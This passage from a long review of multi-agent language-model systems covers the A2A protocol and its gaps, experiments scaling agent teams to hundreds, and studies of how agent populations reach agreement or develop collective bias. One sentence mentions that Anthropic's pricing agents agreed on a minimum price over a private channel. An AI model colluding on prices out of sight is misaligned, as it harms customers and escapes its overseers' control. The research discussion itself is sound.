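Language models remove much of the need for a formal vocabulary, because a hotel agent can understand "two nights, under €150" without one. A2A therefore standardises identifiers, statuses and content types, and leaves the models to interpret the text. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls A2A the "syntactic layer" and expects others to build richer semantics on top of it.

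Free text brings back ambiguity. La Malfa and colleagues give the example "a car is coming", which may be information, a warning or an order. They favour structured languages for exchanges that are routine enough, and natural language for first contact and errors. They also report the opposing view, that natural language is good enough and that developers can make it more efficient. One method cut token use by 28% to 73% by changing which agents send messages to each other, but developers would have to repeat the resource-intensive optimisation for each new task. Another cut the tokens that agents read by 22% and those they wrote by 18%, but its settings also did not carry over to other tasks.

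These figures show how much overhead communication can add, but not which protocol is best. Researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks, change only the protocol, and measure how many tasks the agents finish, how long they take, and how well they recover when a connection breaks. A faster protocol would not necessarily lead to better decisions.

### Standard messages and coordination

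The Linux Foundation's announcement describes coordination as the bottleneck for software that works independently, and claims that A2A "removes that bottleneck". This is partly right, because two agents that can't exchange a task can't coordinate on it. But many of the failures in the experiments above happened even though the agents could exchange messages. Yina Arenas of Microsoft, a supporter of A2A, was more cautious when Google donated the protocol, calling open standards essential but "only part of the equation".

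Suppose that the travel agent also books a flight through an airline's agent. The airline agent completes its task, but the hotel agent then rejects the hotel task because the last room has gone. The traveller now has a flight to Lisbon but no hotel room, although all three agents followed the protocol. A2A doesn't ensure that either both tasks succeed or neither does. The travel agent can't cancel the flight task because it is already complete, and trying would return an error. It has to open a new task to ask for a refund. Only the travel agent knows the whole plan, so the outcome depends on how well it planned. It could have avoided the problem by asking both agents to hold a reservation before confirming either, but its developers would have had to think of that.

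The hotel chain and the traveller also want different prices. Their agents can exchange offers using the "input required" status, but A2A has no rule about when an offer becomes binding. Two hotels' agents could also use valid A2A messages to agree on a minimum price, as Anthropic's pricing agents did over their private channel.

If the hotel agent books the wrong dates, a record of the messages can help to show who made the mistake, but not who should pay for it. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google and PayPal are combining with A2A, addresses part of this problem by handling payment authorisation. More than 60 organisations supported it by April 2026. Together with a related shopping protocol, it can provide cryptographic evidence that a user agreed to a purchase. This evidence is useful if the traveller denies having ordered a room, but much less so if he ordered one and his agent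 misunderstood which night he meant.

A2A also has no standard reputation system that would let a disappointed client warn others. A company writes the Agent Card for its own agent. A signature can show that the hotel chain published the card, but not that the agent is good at booking rooms. Ghumare describes the sample requests on a card as "closer to product copy than to documentation", because other agents read them when deciding where to send work, which gives companies a reason to exaggerate.

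A2A also doesn't limit what a whole group of agents does. The agents that sent 2.4 million requests to Anthropic's job queue could have flooded a hotel agent with valid messages. The hotel agent can restrict each client, but no agent sees the total that thousands of clients send to all hotels. The hotel agent might also pass a booking to a reservation service, whose agent passes it back to the travel company. The task could then go round in a circle without any of the three noticing, because each sees only its own exchange.

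Who could close these gaps depends on who controls the agents, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases. If one organisation controls all of them, it can set a common budget or change the software, as Paliskara and colleagues did when they blocked group orders until the agent had read its messages. If several organisations share a platform, they can agree on a limit, but none can impose it alone. The open internet has no central authority, so any rules have to come from many separate bodies. Companies can use A2A in all three cases, which is probably one reason its rules cover so little beyond the exchange itself. Nearly all the teams in the experiments described so far belonged to the first case, so they provide little evidence of how well A2A works between companies that don't trust one another.

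### Whether to settle standards now

Those who want standards early mainly point to the problems caused by not having them. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that engineers in supply chains and finance had to write new connecting software for every new vendor. It also argues that a standard needs a neutral owner, because otherwise every company that relies on it depends on one vendor's plans, and A2A's supporters include direct competitors. PPC Land's *Rival agentic ad protocols overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab says* gives an example from advertising, where two protocols for agents that buy and sell ads duplicate each other in 13 functions, including pricing, identity and human approval of spending. A company that wants to trade with everyone may have to build all of these twice.

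A common standard also lets everyone benefit from the same safety precautions. For example, when a client leaves an address for updates, A2A's rules advise the remote agent to refuse addresses inside private networks. Otherwise, an attacker could trick the agent into sending requests to computers that the attacker can't reach directly. Many developers working alone would not think of this. La Malfa and colleagues favour standard protocols partly because they want templates with security built in. They also want the protocols' designers to learn from decades of research on older agents.

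ITWeb argues for standard protocols by comparing agents to the internet, which became useful at scale because engineers standardised communication first. The comparison is somewhat selective because it leaves out KQML and FIPA's language, which were also early standards.

The opposing worry is that the industry will commit to a poor design before it has enough experience to recognise a good one. The record so far gives this some support. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, is now wrong in its details. Version 1.0 renamed the commands and replaced the card's single address with a list, and the card file had moved a few months earlier. MCP dropped its opening handshake less than two years after its release. There is also little research to build on. A2A is largely meant for agents that work at their own pace and report back later, but La Malfa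 and colleagues found only 22 works that model or discuss such agents among more than 1,400 articles. And if Dougherty is right that few people use A2A, its designers have not learned much from practice either. Observers raised a similar objection when one of the advertising protocols appeared, asking why the industry needed another standard when companies were underusing those it had, according to PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol divides advertising industry on agentic AI standards*.

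This worry is less serious if people can easily correct a mistake. Mistakes in the message format seem fairly easy to correct. An agent can offer the same service under versions 0.3 and 1.0 of A2A, so its clients don't all have to change on the same day. MCP now puts many new functions into optional extensions with their own version numbers, which developers can replace or abandon without changing the core protocol. Low usage has helped here, because both projects' changes would have been harder to make if thousands of companies had depended on every detail.

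Some choices would be much harder to reverse. Companies may adopt A2A because it doesn't require their agents to reveal how they work. If regulators later required every agent to disclose which model it runs, or to whom it has passed a task, they would take away something those companies value. Identifiers would also be hard to replace once companies have tied contracts and payments to one kind, because they would have to redo the contracts as well as the software. It therefore makes sense to standardise the message envelope now, and to be slower about rules for trust, responsibility and limits on whole groups of agents, which nobody has had much chance to test between companies.

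The Linux Foundation's published plans mostly concern how agents exchange messages. Besides the work on directories, they include a specification for checking that different implementations of A2A work together, more testing tools, and advice on security and deployment. Those tests could show that a travel agent and a hotel agent understand each other's messages, but not what happens when ten thousand travel agents try to book the same hotel for the same weekend.

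## Experiments that enlarge a working team to a hundred agents or more

Qian, Xie and colleagues connected more than a thousand agents well before the large groups of 2026, using a system called MacNet (*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, 2025). MacNet is a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links in which no path leads back to its start. An agent at each node writes or revises a draft, such as a piece of software. An agent on each link criticises the draft and tells the agent at the next node what to change. Because the links have agents too, a graph that links every pair of 50 nodes contains 1,275 agents.

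As Qian and colleagues added agents, the quality of the results followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

$$Q(x) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}}.$$

Here x is a measure of group size, L is the ceiling, $x_0$ is the size at which the rise is steepest, and k sets how sudden the rise is. A curve of this shape can flatten but never turn down. It is also hard to extrapolate from small groups, because measurements at sizes well below $x_0$ provide little information about L.

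MacNet passes drafts along a graph, so it resembles a very long chain of editors more than a thousand colleagues working together at once. The designers decide in advance who hands work to whom, and each agent passes on only the draft, not the conversation behind it. This spares agents from reading what hundreds of others wrote, but it also prevents them from searching for a colleague's discovery, warning an agent elsewhere in the graph or moving to a neglected part of the problem. Later agents can't influence earlier ones.

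### One team of 100 or ten teams of ten

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* tests more directly what happens when an open team grows. The researchers chose 12 long tasks whose results a program could score, ranging from speeding up code for graphics processors to formalising a mathematical proof. Each agent worked for 12 hours (six on one task), and most ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Team members had no manager or assigned roles, but they shared a forum where they could post and read notes at any time.

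The researchers compared three ways of using the same number of agents. They had all the agents work independently and kept the best result, put them all in one team, or divided them into separate teams of ten and kept the best team's result. With 100 agents, separate teams beat independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average advantage across all 12 was 27%. With ten agents, which make a single team, it was 10%.

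The table shows six of the tasks. The researchers also tried single large teams on the first four.

| Task | Average agent | Average team of ten | Best of 100 independent agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes in a network | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Locating groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Inferring underground structure from gravity | 9.5 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
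| Speeding up one layer of a model | 7.27 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Formalising a proof | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Speeding up text generation | 0.72 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Single teams did better at first as they grew, though not steadily, and then got worse. Scores fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. On one of these, the gravity task, the team scored 27.5 and the best lone agent scored 33.1.

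The evidence for this drop is thin. The researchers ran two teams of each size on each task, except on the model-layer task, where only one 100-agent run was graded. That run needed 140 high-end processors for 12 hours, which explains why they didn't do more. If size made no difference, all four scores would still fall by chance about one time in 16. The forum also showed teams of up to ten a full index of posts, but showed teams of 64 and 100 only the newest 100 titles and whatever they hadn't read. Since both sizes had this restriction, it can't easily explain the fall between them, but it may have put both at a disadvantage against smaller teams.

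Teams of ten weren't the best on every task either. On the network task, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100, while twenty teams of five did no better than independent agents. The best arrangement was somewhere between the extremes on all four tasks, and this finding seems the most likely to last.

### Why both extremes lost

The researchers explain the pattern with a simple model of picking the best of several results. Suppose that a budget of B agents forms teams of k, whose scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The expected score of the best team is

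$$V_k(B) = \mu_k + \sigma_k\, a_{B/k},$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

On the network task, single agents had a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. The measured best scores were 81.5 and 95.1. Selecting the best result adds more for the 100 independent agents than for the ten teams, but the agents start from a lower mean. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so it would need a mean of about 92 to match the predicted best score of the ten teams.

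For 9 of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted whether ten teams would beat 100 independent agents, but its estimate of the size of the difference was sometimes far off. On a task about placing advertisements, it predicted a 28% loss for the teams, but they gained 0.7%. The prediction was wrong because a few failed runs made the agents' scores look more variable than their best results were.

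The formula doesn't explain why one team's average score stopped rising as the team grew. The researchers suggest that members copy one another until the whole team is pursuing one solution. In one team of nine working on the pollution task, six of the other eight members resubmitted a colleague's new solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying is useful when the copied solution is the best one available, but in a team of 100 it could leave most members refining the same idea. This explanation of the drop is plausible, but the clearest example of copying comes from small teams.

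The comparison gave each arrangement the same number of agents and hours, but team members used up to 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents, depending on the task. Adding more independent agents would probably not have closed the gap in performance, because 50 of them achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did.

A stronger model reduced the benefit. The researchers ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on eight tasks, comparing separate teams of ten with independent agents. At the largest budget, the teams led on three tasks, one of them by only 2%. Independent agents were slightly ahead on the proof, and the other four tasks were tied. A single agent often came close to the top score on its own.

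The researchers also replaced the forum with an orchestrator in some teams of ten. These teams did worse than both peer teams and independent agents on all three tasks with reported results. Workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could share findings only through it. A lead did help in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, where agents shared a computing budget and the lead could decide whose jobs to stop. Agents searching for the best solution had no similar decision to make.

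*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), from Meta, reports that a single team's performance kept improving up to 128 agents. The agents search a shared store of messages instead of browsing it. Each search returns a limited number of messages, ranked by relevance and by how often other agents have cited them, so an agent has no more to read in a group of 128 than in a group of eight. In the paper's main comparison, which stops at 16 agents, improvement on every benchmark continued only up to eight. If the result at 128 agents holds up, the decline between 64 and 100 agents may be due more to the use of ordinary forums than to the size of the group.

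### Anthropic's groups of 10 to 100

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum where they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

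With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or 3.2 per million. But the independent agents were told to look in the core directories, and about half of the group's findings came from code outside them. Anthropic considers the two methods roughly equal per token within the core directories.

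Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to search, which Anthropic could also have given to independent agents. Communication may still have helped the group use that freedom, since its members built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so someone who wanted to find as many flaws as possible would benefit from using both. The result depended heavily on the model. A group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. Anthropic tested only one group size, so the experiment can't show whether 90 agents would have found twice as many.

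Agents looking for flaws hardly depend on one another, since a flaw that one agent misses doesn't damage the work of the rest. Anthropic chose a harder problem for its other experiment, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. It tried five Claude models and three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another specified the types of team, and the third appointed a chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

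The groups differed more in how they worked. Agents proposed changes to the shared code as pull requests, which someone had to merge into the main version. As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of requests that were merged fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, the Sonnet group opened 876 requests and the Opus group opened 980, and both left most of them unfinished. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

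Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but partly because they avoided one another's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. It took the proportion of each of an agent's files that other agents wrote, then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files the agent mostly wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. The median agent running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview had a low score. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high share of merged requests with relatively high code sharing.

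Neither measure captures quality. A group can merge every request and still produce a game that nobody wants to play, and the better groups did roughly that. Merging is still worth counting, because work that never reaches the main version can't improve the game. The effect of group size on merging depended on the model, so a curve fitted to groups of Opus 4.6 agents would have been badly wrong for the models that came a few months later.

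Anthropic has also run Claude Opus 5.5 in groups of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. Much of the benefit was speed, which doesn't show that 100 agents can solve problems that one agent could not solve with more time.

### What the studies of 256 and 512 agents measured

Some experiments with still larger groups seem to contradict one another, but the researchers meant quite different things by an agent and by success. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, found no significant loss of quality when self-organising groups grew from 64 to 256 agents. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied groups of 8 to 512 and found an "integration bottleneck", in which agents produce more ideas than they combine. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, put the most efficient size for a software team at about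 eight.

| Study | Group sizes | An agent was | Measure compared across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dochkina | 64 to 256 in the main scaling test | One or two calls to a model in the main arrangements | Another model's rating of the answer |
| Venkatesh and Cui | 8 to 512 | A model with tools, working through a shared tree of tasks | How agents delegated, disputed and merged claims |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 to 32 | A model with a role in a software team | Tokens used per agent |

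In Dochkina's most successful arrangement, the agents took turns. Each read what earlier agents had written, chose a role, and either contributed or declined. Such an agent makes one call to a model, so it is much simpler than one that works in a loop with tools for hours. A different model rated each answer for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, on a scale from 0.25 (worst) to 1 (perfect).

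The average rating was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256. A p-value of 0.61 doesn't rule out an effect of group size, but all the averages were within 0.01 of one another, so any effect on this rating was tiny. The ratings were also so close to perfect that more agents could hardly have improved them. The tasks were the easiest of Dochkina's four levels, with one subject and three to five steps, and the model was GPT-4.1-mini. On the hardest level, groups of 32 and 64 averaged 0.614. The comparison up to 256 agents didn't include those harder tasks, where a harmful or helpful effect of size would have been easier to see.

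About 45% of the agents in the group of 256 were idle, leaving roughly 140 that contributed. Declining to contribute is sensible when the work is already done, and it may be why the extra agents didn't reduce quality. They didn't improve it either. Dochkina reports that 256 agents cost 4.6 times as much as 64 and advises developers to spend money on better models instead of more agents.

Venkatesh and Cui's agents were more like those in the other experiments. All the agents in a group had the same model and tools and worked on tasks derived from existing benchmarks for coding, planning and answering questions. Venkatesh and Cui recorded more than 1.5 million events in which an agent delegated work, revised or contradicted a claim, or merged several claims into one. They then traced the cascade of activity that followed from each initial claim.

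The largest cascade grew roughly in proportion to $N^{0.85}$, where $N$ is the number of agents, and the largest merge in proportion to $N^{0.42}$. Going from 8 agents to 512 would therefore make the largest cascade about 34 times as big, but the largest merge only about 6 times. Venkatesh and Cui's ratio for how much activity agents merged fell from 0.21 to 0.07. Effort also became more concentrated, and in large groups the most active tenth of the participating agents did about a third of the work.

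Some of this growth may not come from interaction, because Venkatesh and Cui gave larger groups more work and so more chances to produce an unusually large cascade. Statistical theory predicts almost the same growth from drawing more cascades out of one heavy-tailed distribution (an exponent of 0.82, against the measured 0.85). The two merge ratios also aren't a clean comparison of group sizes, because the higher one comes from short cascades in small groups and the lower one from the largest 1% of cascades in groups of 512.

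Venkatesh and Cui link the bottleneck to failure. Runs did best with a moderate amount of coordination, while 68% of the runs with the most coordination failed. The failed runs contained more contradictions and fewer merges than successful ones with similar activity. But a difficult task can cause both more argument and more failure, so this correlation doesn't show that the arguments caused the failures. Venkatesh and Cui also made agents merge their work when expansion got too far ahead, and report that this improved success. That is better evidence for their explanation, but it doesn't establish that 512 agents do worse than 64, because they related success to the amount of coordination, not to group size.

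Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents building small web applications, such as a ticket-booking system and a library catalogue. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, which they interpret as the point where the extra work of coordination outweighs the benefits of working in parallel. But tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency. If a job always takes 80,000 tokens, dividing it among eight agents reduces the average to 10,000 without saving any tokens. Total token use kept rising as they added agents, so a single agent used the fewest. They didn't report whether the applications improved with team size, and their largest team had 32 agents, so their result is little evidence of how groups of hundreds would perform.

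These findings are compatible, but they don't form a single trend with team size. A group of 256 can contain many agents that sensibly do nothing, the busy members of another group can produce more arguments than they resolve, and a software team can use the fewest tokens per member when it has eight members.

### Whether small teams predicted the larger ones

The most direct test of extrapolation used far fewer than a hundred agents. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) fitted a formula to the results of teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents and used it to predict the results of teams of 7 to 30. The agents answered exam questions and mathematical problems, revised their answers twice, and then voted. In the main condition, they could see one another's answers before revising.

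The formula predicts how many independent agents would give answers as varied as the team's. It extends the earlier calculation for correlated agents by letting the correlation change with team size, as $\rho_n = c\,n^{-\beta}$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + c\,(n-1)\,n^{-\beta}}.$$

When β is 0, this is the earlier formula, with a ceiling of 1/c. When β is between 0 and 1, the effective number of agents keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.

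Across three families of small models, the predictions had an average error of between 5.5% and 12%, compared with 32% to 41% for a simple power law and around 70% for a logistic curve. The logistic curve's large error is a reason for caution about using MacNet's type of curve on the smallest teams, though it doesn't test MacNet itself.

Some of the formula's successful predictions were easy. On multiple-choice questions, it gives five debating agents the variety of 1.14 independent ones and 30 agents the variety of 1.17, so it mainly had to predict no change. Prediction was harder on mathematical problems where each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others', because the effective number rises from about 2.6 to 5.8. When the agents could see one another's answers, 30 of them were equivalent to only about 1.8 independent agents.

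Variety doesn't measure quality, since thirty agents that all give the correct answer have very little variety and need no more. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate and separate revision produced team accuracies within five percentage points of each other, even where the variety of answers differed greatly. Their formula can predict when more agents will stop adding different answers, but not how well a team with tools will do on a long project.

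Extrapolating from small teams would have wrongly predicted how well large teams perform on at least some tasks. Park and colleagues found that teams' advantage over independent agents grew as team size rose from three to five. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* found a similar trend up to ten. But on two of the four tasks, a team of 100 did worse than the independent agents. Copying already occurred in small teams, but their scores did not show at what size it would start to outweigh the benefits of teamwork. The patterns that Venkatesh and Cui studied also varied too much in small groups to estimate well, and became stable only beyond about 64 agents.

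The effect of adding separate teams was easier to predict. The researchers could use the mean and standard deviation of one team of ten to calculate the expected best result from ten such teams, often with reasonable accuracy, because each team of ten behaves the same way whether or not the other 90 agents are working elsewhere. They could not do this for the connected team of 100, because its average depended on how all 100 agents affected one another, so they had to run it.

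## Experiments on how populations of agents reach agreement

A team of 100 agents building a game can go wrong in so many ways that nobody has calculated its behaviour from measurements of one member. Some researchers have therefore studied a much simpler task, in which agents choose between labels, to see whether they all end up with the same one. The task is cheap enough to run with a thousand agents, and simple enough that measuring one agent's responses might be enough to predict the behaviour of the whole population.

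### Two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, divided a population of agents evenly between two options, the letters k and z. Their software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with the letter each one supported, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The answer replaced the agent's previous letter. One round contains as many of these updates as there are agents. *Science Advances* published a revised version of the study in 2026.

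The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and did not see their own previous letter. They got no reward for agreeing, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. Each choice was a single model call without tools.

De Marzo and colleagues used letters as the options because models strongly prefer some words. When the options were "yes" and "no", the agents favoured "yes" whatever the other agents supported. Their preferences between k and z were weak, and the researchers cancelled them by swapping the letters at random during each run.

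In populations of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached complete agreement within ten rounds in all 20 runs. Llama 3 70B agents did so in some runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never reached complete agreement.

### The majority-following equation

Let $N_+$ and $N_-$ be the numbers of agents that support each option. The average opinion is

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}.$$

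An even split gives 0, complete agreement gives 1 or −1, and a split of 30 to 20 gives 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose the first option at each value of m, which is a response function, and found that it closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent picks either option with equal probability. At a very high β, it joins the majority even when the majority is slim. The ten models tested came from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and the equation fitted all of them except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no measurable majority force.

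Suppose 60% of the agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.8, the next agent has a 58% chance of choosing that option. This is less than the option's current share, so its lead tends to shrink. If β is 1.5, the chance is 65%, so the lead tends to grow.

The general rule follows from the agent's expected choice. A choice counts as +1 with probability P(m) and as −1 otherwise, so its expected value is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). As agents replace old choices with new ones, the average opinion moves towards that value:

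$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \tanh(\beta m) - m,$$

with time measured in rounds. It stops moving when

$$m = \tanh(\beta m).$$

This is a mean-field prediction, which replaces the individual interactions with their average effect. Physicists use the same equation in the Curie-Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet in which every atom tends to line up with all the others.

An even split, m = 0, always solves the equation, but it may not last. When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so m changes at a rate of about (β − 1)m. If β is below 1, any small lead disappears. At β = 0.8, for example, m = 0 is the only solution. If β is above 1, a small lead grows until the S-curve flattens. At β = 1.5, it stops growing when m is about 0.86, which means about 93% of the agents agree on one option, and chance decides which one.

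### How large a population can agree completely

A 93% majority is stable but not complete, because each agent still has a 7% chance of choosing the other option. De Marzo and colleagues counted a population as having agreed only if every agent supported the same option, at which point the run ended. Full agreement requires β to be well above 1, and larger populations need a higher β.

When β is fairly high, the share of dissenters is roughly $e^{-2\beta}$, so a population of N has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ of them at any time. That number equals one when

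$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N.$$

If β is above this value, random fluctuations soon bring the number of dissenters to zero. If β is well below it, they do so very rarely, and the average wait for complete agreement grows exponentially with N. At β = 2, about 2% of agents dissent. In a population of 50, that is about one agent, which will soon switch. In a population of 1,000, it is about 20, and the chance that none dissents at a given moment is far below one in a million.

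The critical group size is the size beyond which a population stops reaching agreement in practice. De Marzo and colleagues calculated it as the number of agents, N, at which a model's β falls to ½ ln N. The required β rises from 1.96 for 50 agents to 3.45 for 1,000. The measured β tended to fall as the population grew, so most models reached a limit. The table compares the sizes in an early version of the preprint with the published sizes, as reported in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*.

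| Model | Early preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 50 | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 150 | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at least 1,000 | about 1,000, possibly more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | at least 1,000 | at least 1,000 (the largest size tested) |

The estimates fell because the early preprint required only β = 1, which is enough for a majority to form but not for everyone to agree. The critical size therefore depends partly on how much agreement one requires. A population of 1,000 with a β of 2 does not meet the stricter requirement even though 98% of its members agree, which would be enough for many purposes.

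The evidence is also thin at the largest sizes. In the early preprint, the agreement times for GPT-4 Turbo came from three runs with 500 agents and only one with 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues also tried five prompts that made almost the same request, and two of them gave Llama 3 70B a very different response function that the equation did not describe well. A critical size therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and rewording the prompt could change it.

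More capable models generally had a higher β. In populations of 50, β had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues also compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, a debated limit of about 150 to 300 people in a stable social network. The comparison is loose, because maintaining 200 relationships has little in common with reading a list of 200 letters. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so their limits don't apply directly to 2026 models.

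### Whether the limit comes from reading long lists

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, measured β again with the same prompt and six models, some of them much newer. He points out that if β always stayed above 1, a majority would form in a population of any size, so a limit can exist only if β falls as the population grows. Itkin attributes the fall to perception. An agent in a population of 1,000 reads a list of 999 letters and may not detect that 520 of them are k.

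The measurements fit this account fairly well. The models recognised a three-to-one majority at every list length, and only small majorities became harder to follow in longer lists. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even small majorities in long lists, so they had no limit by Itkin's definition. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β fell as the list grew, and Itkin estimated limits of about 900 to 1,600 agents.

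Itkin then added the number of supporters of each option to GPT-4o's prompt, and β no longer fell as the list grew. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's limit came from how each agent handled the list, not from interactions between the agents.

It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o could not perceive the majority, because the added sentence may have suggested that the numbers were what mattered. Itkin also ran a control in which GPT-4o only had to say which option was more common, and GPT-4o's β stayed flat as the list grew. He takes this as support, because it suggests longer prompts alone don't cause the decline. But it also means GPT-4o could find the majority in a long list when asked to.

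De Marzo and colleagues had found much the same when they asked models for the most frequent letter in a sequence. With 501 letters split almost evenly, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had shown no tendency to follow the majority. They concluded that the limit came from the social form of the question. Both explanations can hold if agents can count but often don't when asked which option they want to support. Researchers could test this by having agents write down the tally themselves before choosing.

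Itkin's "no limit" also refers to a lasting majority, not to complete agreement. With a β of 1.9, about 97% of DeepSeek agents would agree in a population of any size, but by the ½ ln N rule they would agree completely only in populations of up to about 45. The estimates for individual models are also uncertain. Itkin's limit for GPT-4o is more than ten times the published one, partly because his requirement is looser, but it is also about six times the limit in the early preprint, which used the same requirement as his. He warns that his method overestimates β in small populations. The effect of the tally is probably more useful to people who build such systems, since a shared board that displays totals might let a much larger group settle on one choice.

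### The naming game

Agents in a real group rarely see everyone's choice at once. In the naming game, which researchers have long used to study how people come to share words, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a short list without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees what its partner chose and remembers its last few meetings. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a population, so the agents have no reason to aim for general agreement.

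Ashery and colleagues (2025) had language models play this game and found that populations of a few dozen agents could settle on a shared word without a leader. Some words also won more often than others, even when a single agent had no preference between them. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, call this tendency collective bias and investigate how it changes with population size.

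Flint and colleagues replaced each model with a table of its responses, because running thousands of models through enough meetings would have cost too much. Their agents chose between two words and remembered at most five meetings. Each meeting had four possible outcomes, so an agent could have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The researchers prompted the model with each memory and recorded its probability of choosing each word. The simulated agents then drew their words from these probabilities. In test runs, the simulated agents behaved very much like agents that called the model for every choice.

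### How group size changes the bias

Flint and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". They ran each combination 1,000 times with 24 agents. The population sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created a new one. For example, single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations of them settled on "African" more often.

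A population could also reverse the preference of its individual agents. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Single agents of Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

Larger populations settled on the same option more consistently. Among GPT-4o populations that reached agreement, about 60% settled on "African" with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A developer who tested only groups of three might conclude that the agents slightly favour "African", when a large deployment would almost certainly settle on it.

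This happens because chance matters less in a large population. A few lucky matches early on can fill most agents' memories with one word when the population is small, and the other agents soon adopt it. With many agents, lucky matches for the two words roughly cancel out, so the result depends on small regularities in how agents react to memories containing both words.

Agents with no initial preference can still develop a bias as a group. Suppose agents start out equally likely to choose X or Y. After a mismatch, an agent that said X and heard Y switches to Y 60% of the time, but an agent that said Y and heard X switches to X only 50% of the time. Every mismatch involves one agent of each kind, so together they choose Y 55% of the time at their next meetings. In a group of four, chance typically moves the share choosing Y by about 25 percentage points, which hides this advantage. Among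 10,000 agents, chance moves it by only about half a point, so Y will almost certainly take the lead. Testing only an agent's first choice would not detect the effect of these reactions, which could even reverse a slight initial preference for X.

Beyond a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". The number of agents a test needs therefore varies with the model and the words.

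For very large populations, Flint and colleagues could calculate the outcome without simulating individual agents. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory k, then

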